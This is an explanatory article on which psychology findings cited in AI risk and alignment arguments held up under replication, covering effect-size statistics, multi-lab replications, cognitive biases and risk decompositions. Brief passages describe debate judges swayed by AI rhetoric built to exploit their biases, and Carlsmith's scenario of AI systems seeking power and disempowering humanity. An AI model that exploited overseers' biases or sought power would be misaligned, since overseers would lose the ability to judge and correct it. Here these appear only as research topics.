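# Which psychology findings used in AI risk and alignment arguments survived replication

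## How is a psychology finding tested, and what counts as surviving?

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on claims about human minds. Some of these claims are about how the public and its leaders may misjudge a catastrophe that has never happened before, and others are about the people who build and supervise AI systems. AI alignment means making such systems reliably do what people want. Much of the current practice uses human feedback, in which people rate or compare a system's outputs and developers train it on those judgements. Researchers also work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that would let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot fully check. Systematic errors in human judgement would matter to all of this work, and writers on AI risk have used experimental psychology to describe those errors.

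Many of the borrowed findings date from before the 2010s, when psychologists began repeating one another's experiments on a large scale. Some effects replicated well, others turned out smaller, and some disappeared. Telling these outcomes apart takes a few statistical concepts.

### Effect sizes, and how small studies inflate them

For experiments that compare two groups, psychologists usually report effect size as d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). At a d of 0.2, the groups overlap almost completely, and a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a d of 0.8, the figure is about 71%. The other common measure is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring r gives the share of variation that two variables have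 in common, so an r of 0.25 corresponds to about 6% and an r of 0.10 to 1%.

Researchers call a result statistically significant when data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. A study's power is its chance of producing a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size.

In an experiment with 20 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the observed d up or down by about 0.32 (the standard error). A result must be about 2.02 standard errors from zero to be significant, which requires an observed d of about 0.64. If the true d is 0.2, roughly nine in every hundred such experiments will find a significant effect in the right direction. All of them will overstate the effect at least threefold, even if nobody cheated, because smaller results would not be significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2, the experimenter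 would need about 390 people per group.

The harm comes when the other ninety-odd experiments go unpublished. Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, and psychology shows clear signs of it. Van Aert and van Assen (2017), in *Examining reproducibility in psychology*, point out that about 95% of published studies report significant results in the predicted direction, while estimates of average power in the field run from 0.35 to 0.47. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with that power would find a significant result less than half the time. Kühberger, Fritz and Scherndl (2014), in *Publication Bias in Psychology*, drew 1,000 articles at random and found a correlation of −0.45 between sample size and effect size, meaning that smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Some of that correlation may be innocent, since a researcher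 who expects a big effect can reasonably plan a small study, but publication bias in the 20-person example would produce the same pattern.

### Repeating the experiment

A direct replication is a new study that repeats an earlier one's method as closely as possible with new participants. Replicators now usually preregister, which means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data. This stops them from trying several analyses and keeping the one that gives the result they wanted. In a multi-lab replication, many laboratories run one protocol at the same time and pool their results. The organisers report the outcome whatever it is, so there is little publication bias.

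The best-known series of this kind is Many Labs. Its second round, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), repeated 28 classic and recent findings with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories. Fifteen replicated by the usual test of significance. The median effect size (d) fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15, according to *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*. An earlier project by the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated a broad set of psychology studies, mostly once each, and the mean effect size (r) fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

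The widest recent test is Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) reports the programme's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The replication studies had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and had the same pattern as the original. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median effect size (r) fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Results in psychology were similar, with 49.0% of 58 papers replicating and the median r falling from 0.29 to 0.11.

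The figure of about half depends on how one defines success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original study with its replication and counting a success if the combined effect is significant. This is generous, because every original was already a positive result. The lowest comes from requiring the original estimate to fall inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the new data. An effect that is real but half as large as first reported will often fail this severe test.

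SCORE's sample is limited to quantitative papers from 54 fairly prominent journals, and to claims of a positive result. Some shrinkage in effect sizes was therefore bound to occur, because a selection of positive results will include more lucky overestimates than underestimates. The project chose 1,500 eligible papers at random, but whether anyone then replicated a paper depended on cost, time and willing experts. The papers date from 2009 to 2018, while many of the findings that AI arguments use are decades older, and Tyner and colleagues note that replicability could be higher or lower further back. An older finding isn't necessarily less reliable. The framing effect, a shift in people's choices when the same options are worded as gains or as losses, dates from 1981, and *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) gives a pooled effect of 0.44 standard deviations for it across 55 estimates from Many Labs 2,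 with no sign of publication bias. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) suggests that journals have tightened their rules on sharing data and code, so newer work may be sounder than SCORE's sample. SCORE is best used as a base rate. Someone who knows only that a finding appeared in a good journal between 2009 and 2018 should give it roughly even odds of replicating.

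A single replication often doesn't settle whether an effect exists or how large it is. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) reanalysed the SCORE data to see whether each original study and its replication together pointed clearly to a zero, small, medium or large effect. In psychology, 36.6% of the pairs did not. The original usually provided the weaker evidence, with a median sample in psychology of 107 people, compared with 540 in the replication. The 2015 project's results look similar. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, 15 of 72 replications strongly supported an effect, none strongly supported its absence, and the other 57 fell in between.

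### Why a meta-analysis is weaker evidence than it looks

A meta-analysis statistically pools many studies of the same question. Pooling reduces random error, so it makes up for small samples when the set of studies is unbiased, but it doesn't correct for studies being selected by their results. Suppose the pool holds only the significant results from the experiments above, with 20 people per group. Fifty such studies of a true effect of 0.2 will average more than 0.64, and with a thousand people per group in total, the estimate will look very precise.

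*Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) covers 15 psychology topics that had both a meta-analysis and a preregistered multi-lab replication. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15, and on average the meta-analytic effect was almost three times as large as the replication effect. Kvarven and colleagues also tried three statistical methods for correcting the meta-analyses for publication bias, but none brought the estimates much closer to the replications.

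Individual cases show the same gap. Infants prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with them, but the preference is about half as strong as the literature implied. A meta-analysis of 34 studies put it at a d of 0.67, and a replication in 67 laboratories with 2,329 infants put it at 0.35 (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*). The effect for ego depletion, the idea that willpower runs down with use, shrank much more. *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) reports that it was 0.6 standard deviations in a naive meta-analysis but is below 0.1, or absent, in bias-corrected work and credible replications.

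Researchers still dispute how much of the gap publication bias explains. In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) tested a worst case on the same 15 topics by discarding every significant result in the expected direction and averaging the rest. In 62% of the 13 meta-analyses where they could do this, the average effect was still larger than the multi-lab replication had found. So publication bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap, at least if it filters studies by significance alone, as their calculation assumes.

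They also found that meta-analytic and replication estimates rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.72. A meta-analysis can therefore help show which effects are larger, even when its estimates are too high. Their best-fitting line pairs a meta-analytic d of 0.4 with a replication d of about 0.14, and a meta-analytic d of 0.22 with a replication d of roughly zero. Fifteen points are too few for the line to reliably convert one estimate into the other, but a modest meta-analytic effect with no multi-lab replication behind it is very weak support for an argument.

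### Changed materials and changed people

Defenders of a finding that did not replicate often answer that the new study differed too much from the original, and they can be right. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment on American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. It is unclear whether a replication today should use Obama again or the current president. One multi-lab project tested whether imagining a friendly meeting with a member of another group makes people readier for a real one. Muslims were the other group at 34 of 35 sites, although the sites were in nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differ. Lewis and colleagues discuss that case and report one of their own, an experiment on how people learn categories. The original effect size was d = 1.49, and the first replication found 0.17. After the replicators removed a handful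 of small differences in method, they found 0.71.

Anyone can offer this explanation after any failure, so it needs its own test. Critics of the 2015 project had blamed its failures on small samples and on protocols that did not follow expert advice. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur, Baranski and colleagues, 2020) retested ten of the findings in several laboratories, using both the 2015 protocols and revised versions that had passed formal peer review in advance. The revisions made almost no difference. The median r was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the 2015 protocols, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Klein and colleagues likewise found that results in Many Labs 2 depended mainly on which effect they were testing, and varied little between laboratory and online sessions or between Western, rich, educated samples and others.

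Setting matters for some effects. In the first Many Labs project, eight of sixteen effects varied significantly between sites, as Li and colleagues note. A defender can explain a failed replication by identifying the difference that mattered and showing that restoring the original condition restores the effect. A general appeal to context is not enough, and it also weakens the case for applying the finding elsewhere. If an effect vanishes when the wording changes or the participants live in another country, there is little reason to expect it among engineers at an AI company.

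### Verdicts

Whether an effect exists, how large it is and whether it generalises are separate questions, and an argument may depend on only one of them. A warning that people can be biased in some direction requires only that the bias exists, but a claim that the bias will overwhelm the training signal in human feedback also requires it to be large. The five verdicts below cover existence and size.

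| Verdict | Evidence that earns it |
|---|---|
| Held up | Large preregistered replications, preferably in many laboratories, find the effect at roughly its original size |
| Held up but smaller | Such replications find the effect in the original direction and clearly above zero, but well below its original size |
| Contested | Good replications disagree with each other or with bias-corrected meta-analyses, or the data cannot separate a small effect from none |
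| Failed | Large replications find an effect near zero, with enough participants to rule out one of the size first reported |
| Not tested | Nobody has published a direct replication large enough to tell |

One non-significant replication is not enough to label a finding "failed", because a single pair of studies is often inconclusive. "Not tested" does not count against a finding, though the base rate from SCORE is a reason to treat it as tentative. The original explanation for a finding that "held up" may still be wrong, because a replication that copies a flaw in the original design can reproduce the result.

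An effect found in one group and task may not hold for other people, tasks or stakes, so generalisation needs separate evidence. Multi-lab projects are not well suited to providing it, because their organisers usually standardise the materials to measure one version of an effect precisely. Li and colleagues point out that a fully standardised protocol leaves little variation from which to learn where the effect weakens or stops. A volunteer who answers a short questionnaire about an imaginary choice has no practice at the task and nothing to lose by a wrong answer, whereas a paid rater who compares AI outputs all day has plenty of practice, and an engineer deciding whether to shut down a misbehaving system has a lot to lose. Practice and stakes might weaken a bias or strengthen it, and only studies of such people doing this work can settle which.

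## What do AI risk and alignment arguments take from psychology?

Writers on AI use psychological findings to explain why people misjudge the risk, to describe flaws in the human judgements that AI systems learn from, and to predict how the people who supervise those systems will fail. Some of their arguments depend on the findings, while others use them only as illustrations.

### Explaining why people misjudge the risk

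Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, borrows the most extensively from psychology. His *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) reviews research on heuristics, which are mental shortcuts, and the biases, or systematic errors, that they produce. It covers existential risk in general, meaning any threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, with AI as one example among several. Most of the biases come from the research programme that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s, while bystander apathy comes from social psychology.

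| Bias | The tendency | What Yudkowsky uses it to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind | People may underestimate extinction because it has never happened to them |
| Hindsight bias | Thinking, once the outcome is known, that it was easier to predict than it was | Societies guard against the last disaster and neglect the next surprise |
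| Conjunction fallacy | Judging a detailed story likelier than a simpler one that it contains | Vivid scenarios, whether of danger or of safety, seem too likely |
| Confirmation bias | Favouring evidence that supports what one already believes | Analysts may look harder for mistakes in a calculation with an unwelcome answer |
| Anchoring | Staying too close to a number or idea met earlier | Films such as *The Terminator* shape expectations about AI |
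| Affect heuristic | Judging risks and benefits by one overall good or bad feeling | News of a technology's benefits makes it seem less risky |
| Scope neglect | Caring little more about a problem as the number of victims grows | A tenfold rise in possible deaths hardly strengthens the will to prevent them |
| Overconfidence, including the planning fallacy | Being wrong more often than one's stated confidence implies, and expecting projects to go to plan | An expert's "million to one" may really be closer to twenty to one |
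| Bystander apathy | Being less likely to act in an emergency when others are present | Few people respond to existential risks |

Every entry in the right-hand column goes beyond the experiments, which mostly concerned everyday quantities, small gambles or familiar hazards. Yudkowsky acknowledges that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk at the time, and says there should be.

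Ten years later the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a similar but shorter account for a research agenda on AI and human survival. It dealt with developers who might deploy a system without realising it was uncontrollable, or might wrongly believe its goals were safe. Critch named five biases that could mislead them: the illusion of control, insensitivity to scale, escalating commitment to a failing plan, a growing fondness for the familiar, and optimism about one's own risks.

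The most recent of these texts, Seth Herd's *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), argues that people who study AI risk are probably too confident, whatever they believe. Herd, who worked on the brain basis of cognitive biases before moving to alignment, blames confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by what one wants to be true. Both should matter more where direct evidence is scarce, and Herd roughly calculates how modest biases might compound over several stages of thought.

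### Describing flaws in the data that AI learns from

An AI system that learns from people's judgements may learn to produce whatever they wrongly approve of. Irving and Askell (2019), then working at the AI company OpenAI, based a research proposal on this concern in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argue that alignment methods which ask people questions depend on the quality of the answers, and that only experiments on people can measure that quality.

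Irving and Askell take from psychology a general picture of biased judgement and dual-process theory, the view that thinking is either fast and intuitive (Type 1) or slow and deliberate (Type 2). They expect direct questions to elicit mostly Type 1 answers, whereas developers would want a combination of both types. They also apply confirmation bias to debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. A judge who readily accepts misleading evidence for a favoured view would reward the system that supplies it. They suggest that debate might work with judges above some threshold of ability and make matters worse with judges below it, but they describe this model as "only intuition".

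### Predicting how supervisors will fail

Work on human oversight relies mainly on automation bias, which means following an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. The European Union's AI Act calls for overseers of high-risk systems to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns that passage into a checklist for recruiters.

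The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the evidence on automation bias from aviation and monitoring tasks to newer studies of AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. In the earlier tasks, users missed problems that the automation did not flag and acted on its bad advice. The report adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the stronger claim that overseeing an AI agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It lists automation bias, anchoring and complacency among the problems that designers should prevent.

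Scalable oversight researchers have begun to test such predictions directly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites automation bias and confirmation bias as reasons to expect that evaluators will defer too much to a system they believe is usually right. In one of its two studies, people checked an AI system's answers by searching online and became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI-written debates, and their verdicts shifted towards whichever side used rhetoric designed to exploit a bias.

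### The deletion test

We can test how much an argument depends on a finding by removing the finding and checking whether the conclusion still follows. This test gives opposite results for two cases from Yudkowsky's chapter.

The first involves a fictional woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman described her as bright, outspoken and concerned as a student with social justice, and asked 88 undergraduates to rank several statements about her by probability. Of these, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, for any two claims A and B,

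P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Yudkowsky uses the Linda experiment to warn about reassurances of the form "this technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E", where the failure of any one could be fatal. If each of the five independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That figure would be the same if nobody had run the experiment, or if every participant had answered correctly. The warning about long chains of conditions therefore doesn't depend on the experiment, but the further claim that audiences tend to find the detailed version more convincing would lose its support without it, because that is a claim about people.

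In experiments on bystander apathy that Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in 1969, smoke seeped into a room where participants were waiting. Of those who waited alone, 75% left to report it. When three participants waited together, someone reported it in 38% of the groups. When a participant waited with two of the experimenters' accomplices, who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. The usual explanation is that each person expects someone else to act, and also looks to the others to judge whether there is an emergency, sees that they seem calm, and stays calm too.

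Yudkowsky offers the bystander effect as one possible answer to sceptics who ask why more people aren't doing something about an existential risk if it is real. Without the experiments, this answer is only a guess. People might instead be inactive because they have examined the arguments and found them weak, or because they have never heard of them, and there would be no reason to favour mutual reassurance over these explanations. Part of the reply would still hold, because people can fail to act on a real danger for many reasons. But the specific claim that people stay passive because they are watching one another is true only if the effect exists and generalises from a few strangers in a smoky room to whole professions over many years.

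The test applies to each conclusion separately, and a single text can contain both kinds. Irving and Askell give four reasons why people may answer questions badly, and only one is bias. People may also lack the relevant knowledge, as when a layperson must decide whether an injury amounts to malpractice. The problem may require more computation than a person can manage, or the right answer may depend on a particular community's customs. Those three reasons alone would justify their call for experiments, and failed replications in psychology would strengthen it by leaving more uncertainty about how people judge. Failed replications would be more of a threat to their prediction that confirmation bias could make debate reward falsehood.

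Recchia and colleagues depend less on older research because they measured over-reliance themselves. Their participants became more confident in wrong answers, and that result would stand even if the classic studies of automation bias turned out to be unsound, although its explanation would again be uncertain.

### What these writers have said about replication

In 2008 Yudkowsky told readers who doubted the experiments that researchers had already tried the obvious variations, such as warning participants about a bias or paying them for accuracy, and found the results robust. One study in China offered the equivalent of three months' salary. Such checks can show that an effect isn't just due to carelessness, but they can't rule out publication bias. Large preregistered replications came some years later.

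Some of the borrowed findings later failed to replicate. LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning, has published much of the writing on AI risk. According to its entry on the replication crisis, early posts referred to irreproducible results, such as those on priming. In priming, exposure to a word, image or idea affects a person's later responses, often without the person noticing.

*The Cognitive Science of Rationality* (2011), an introductory post on thinking errors, includes a note added in 2021 that concedes some of its studies might be tainted. The note maintains that the main ideas still hold: human reasoning is flawed, and people can improve it. The first idea doesn't depend on any single experiment. The post's practical advice is less secure. For example, it recommends imagining each step of a project in order to finish on time, and cites a single study in which 41% of the students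 who did so met their deadlines, compared with 14% of a control group.

In 2018, Critch tried to avoid this problem by choosing biases that had reproduced well. But the supporting studies all dated from 2007 or earlier, and for several of the biases the main evidence was a meta-analysis of published experiments, which is weaker support than a multi-lab replication.

Herd had newer evidence and reports failed replications as well as successful ones. According to Herd, the finding that more expert people are more biased has not replicated, while the finding that balanced evidence can harden existing beliefs is real but the effect is rare. Yudkowsky's chapter uses both findings to support a warning that learning about biases can make people reason worse by giving them more ways to dismiss their opponents. Without those findings, it is unclear how often this happens, but the advice to examine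 arguments you agree with as hard as those you disagree with is still good.

### The symmetry problem

Even a bias that replicates may not help either side of a dispute about AI risk. Availability bias, for example, could distort estimates in either direction. Nobody remembers an extinction, so people may underestimate the chance of one. But research on this bias also found that people overestimate rare causes of death that newspapers cover heavily, and films and news stories have made AI catastrophe easy to imagine, so people may overestimate that risk. Knowing only that the bias exists is not enough to tell which influence is stronger.

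Herd suggests that motives also vary, since some people may want to look forward to a bright future, while others may be attached to seeing themselves as farsighted or willing to face doom. Careers and friendships can depend on an optimistic or a pessimistic view.

Probability theory can seem to favour either side, depending on which outcome is assumed to need many things to happen. Herd compares two estimates from 2022. Joe Carlsmith listed six steps that must all occur for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed three broad conditions that must all hold for things to go well, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. A critic could accuse Soares of making catastrophe look likely by splitting success into many requirements, or accuse Carlsmith of the reverse. The conjunction rule holds in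 both models, so it can't show which one describes the world better.

A critic who uses the bias to favour one side needs evidence that it is stronger among the people on the other side, or that it pushes judgements of this particular risk in one direction. Critch accepted that insensitivity to scale could produce errors both ways, but he focused on underestimation because, he claimed, AI researchers were well funded and generally optimistic. That claim may have been correct in 2018, but the experiments on scale provide no evidence for it. Yudkowsky himself advises finding an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing the psychology behind them, and argues that the psychology does not matter if there are no factual errors.

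The difficulty is smaller for claims about training data and supervision. A rater's systematic error can damage training whether it favours optimists or pessimists, so its direction doesn't have to be established. The direction of automation bias is known by definition, because the term means trusting a machine despite contrary evidence. Claims about these errors depend more on how often people doing the actual work make them and how much harm they do.

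## Are people as bad at estimating unlikely and distant events as the arguments say?

Six of the biases on Yudkowsky's list affect how people estimate numbers, probabilities and dates: anchoring, availability, hindsight bias, the conjunction fallacy, overconfidence and the planning fallacy. Anchoring has one of the best replication records in psychology. Some of the others have few large direct replications, and critics have argued for decades that badly chosen or worded questions produced part of the error.

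### Anchoring and availability

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a low number and 45% among people who had seen 65, although everyone had watched the wheel produce the number.

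Anchoring held up in its best replication, which comes from the first Many Labs project. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues tested it with four questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Between about 5,300 and 5,600 people answered each question. The effects ranged from a d of 1.17 to 2.42, and all four were significant in all 36 samples. The study that first used these questions found an average of 0.93, but it had a different design, so the larger figures don't mean that the effect has grown.

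The successful replication of anchoring in Many Labs is weak evidence about other classic findings. The blog post *What we can and can't learn from the Many Labs Replication Project* (2013) notes that the organisers chose several effects, including anchoring, because earlier replications had succeeded. Many Labs also presented the anchor as information before asking for an estimate, so some participants may sensibly have taken it as a hint, though that can't explain the result with the wheel.

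The size of the anchoring effect varied between samples, and Klein and colleagues suggest that differences in knowledge may be the reason, since someone who knows the height of Everest doesn't need an anchor to estimate it. If so, anchoring should be a particular problem for AI forecasts, because nobody knows the answers, and a survey that mentions a year before asking for one is likely to get answers close to it. Yudkowsky's example of *The Terminator* goes further beyond the evidence, because the film supplies a story and these experiments show only that numbers influence numerical estimates.

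The evidence for availability is weaker. In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman asked whether letters such as R appear more often in first or third place in English words. Most people chose first, supposedly because words that begin with R come to mind more easily. All five letters in the test are more common in third place, but most consonants are more common in first place, so anyone who had picked up the general pattern would have got these five wrong. In 1998, Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a broader set of letters in German. Their participants' judgements roughly followed the true frequencies and did not fit the availability account.

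A 1978 study of causes of death by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues matters more for arguments about risk. Participants thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, but uncertain guesses tend to fall near the middle of a range anyway. A follow-up that counted reports of deaths in two newspapers gave better evidence for availability. People's errors correlated with the coverage at 0.85 and 0.89.

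Neither the letter study nor the work on causes of death appears to have had a large preregistered replication, so the verdict on availability is "not tested". Yudkowsky also cites field studies of flood plains, where people seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. These studies are closer to the claim that people underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened, but people may neglect flood risk for other reasons, such as cost.

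### Hindsight bias

In his 1975 experiments, Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of an unfamiliar event, such as a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, and didn't tell a fifth group which one had. The students then estimated how probable they would have thought each outcome beforehand. Each of the four groups gave the outcome it had been told a substantially higher probability than the other groups did.

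In 2021, Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong, which has repeated more than 120 studies, repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people and a related one from 1977 with 608 (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*). The online atlas of replications kept by the open-science organisation FORRT lists an average effect of d = 0.60 under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* and d = 0.40 under *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

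The atlas also lists two failures to replicate the 1975 work. Their conclusions are so similar that both may come from the same data from 431 people in Brazil. Pooling all the comparisons in that sample gave a d of 0.12, a fifth of the effect Chen and colleagues found in their larger study. The verdict is "contested", though the disagreement is mainly about the size of the effect, since even the Brazilian estimate was above zero.

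Hindsight bias could lead an inquiry into an AI accident to overestimate how obvious the warning signs had been. In a study based on a real legal case, participants decided whether a city should have paid someone to watch a drawbridge that could cause a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% thought it had been likely enough to make the city negligent. Instructing a third group to avoid the bias barely changed the result (56%). People's memories of how well they foresaw AI progress are also suspect, so forecasters should be judged on predictions they wrote down at the time.

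### The conjunction fallacy and the meaning of "and"

The Linda problem, in which most people rank "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller", has drawn the most persistent objections about wording. In 1991, Gigerenzer proposed that many errors of this kind become smaller or disappear when people think about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer later described 200 women who resembled Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement, people no longer made the error.

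Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people who see both descriptions can notice that one group contains the other. When they gave the descriptions to separate groups of students, the fallacy reappeared, even when the question asked for frequencies. Hertwig then objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone in either category, just as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one of the two. In Hertwig's experiment, 30% of the people who judged this phrase asked which meaning to use.

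The two sides then agreed to run experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman asked each group of participants how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a single description. Hertwig expected the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the effect, and Kahneman did not. Feldman's group repeated the test with 1,032 people in a preregistered study, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). The study left out the filler questions about other occupations that some of the earlier experiments had included.

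| Average estimate, out of 100 people like Linda | 2001, one filler | 2001, no fillers | 2001, five fillers | 2021, no fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | – | – |

If people respected the conjunction rule, none of the lower three rows would exceed the first. In 2001, all three were significantly higher when there was one filler. Without fillers, only the ambiguous "and" produced the fallacy, as Hertwig had predicted. Kahneman suspected that people tend to analyse a question asked on its own, but judge by resemblance when comparing several. In a third experiment with five fillers, the effect returned with both phrases tested, which supported Kahneman.

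Hertwig's clearer phrase made almost no difference in the 2021 replication (d = −0.03), although it should have worked because the study had no fillers. The fallacy's effect size was about half a standard deviation with either phrase, similar to the average across the 2001 experiments. Ambiguity in the word "and" therefore doesn't explain the fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman also checked whether people read the shorter description as excluding the extra detail, so that "bank teller" would mean "bank teller but not a feminist". *Debating the conjunction fallacy* (Collins, 2019) recounts that 60 of the 62 doctors they asked about a medical version of the problem had read the shorter description correctly. In another experiment, 125 students bet real money on sequences of dice rolls, and 65% chose a longer sequence that could not be likelier to appear than a shorter one on offer, because it contained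 the shorter one.

Chandrashekar and colleagues found the fallacy for Linda but not for James, a college dropout from an artistic family. If anything, people gave a slightly lower estimate for "Republicans and artists" than for "Republicans" alone. This may be because the two halves of James's description were closer in plausibility. People thought about 18 in 100 men like James would be Republicans and 36 would be artists, compared with 10 bank tellers and 58 feminists for Linda. The fallacy may occur only when a very implausible claim is paired with a very fitting detail that makes it seem right.

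Scenarios about the future can have that structure. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher probabilities. For the same reason, detailed stories about AI could seem more likely than they are.

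### Two ways to break down the risk from AI

Suppose that a catastrophe requires six steps, and that each has a 70% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

If each step has a 90% chance, the answer is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

A modest change at every step makes the result about four and a half times as large. The result also depends on each figure being the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If each step had a 70% chance on its own, but a common cause made either all of them happen or none, the chance of catastrophe would be 70%.

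Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% has this form. Its six steps are:

1. By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in highly damaging ways.
5. They go on to disempower humanity.
6. That amounts to an existential catastrophe.

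Carlsmith gave these steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had occurred.

Soares instead lists what must go right. The world must be in a state where AI can be put to good use, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations that have the technology must use it well. Soares put the chance of disaster above 90%, which leaves a chance of less than 10% that all three conditions hold. A 46% chance for each condition, multiplied together, would be enough to produce that figure.

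Someone who answers "about 70%" to every question would get a 12% chance of catastrophe from a six-step list like Carlsmith's, where every step must happen for catastrophe to occur, and a 66% chance from Soares's three conditions, which must all be met to avoid it. Both lists can therefore be accused of bias. People hesitate to put any single step close to 100%, which lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe in Carlsmith's list and of success in Soares's. Either list may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky has called this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

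Neither of these errors is the conjunction fallacy, because multiplying the probabilities of the steps can never make the combination more likely than one of the steps. Readers may still commit the fallacy themselves if they find either account convincing as a story.

Yudkowsky treats human extinction as a disjunctive event, one that any of several causes could bring about, and cites evidence that people underestimate the probability of such events. Seven independent dangers with a 10% chance each give a 52% chance that at least one will happen, which is higher than most people would guess. But whether AI catastrophe is more like seven separate dangers or six necessary steps depends on AI and the institutions around it. Forecasters can still estimate the risk both ways, and if the two answers differ, they have to change at least one input.

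### Overconfidence and the planning fallacy

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions, such as total US egg production. Only about 2% of the true answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6% did. In another experiment, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were right 90% of the time, which justifies odds of only nine to one. Findings like these support Yudkowsky's warning about experts who call a disaster a million-to-one chance.

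Gigerenzer also objected that people who write quizzes like questions with surprising answers, which make anyone look overconfident. In 1991, Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting asked people which of two German cities was larger. When the cities were drawn at random, average confidence was only about one percentage point above accuracy. On a typical set of selected quiz questions, the gap was about 14 points. Kahneman and Tversky replied that other studies with randomly chosen questions had still found overconfidence.

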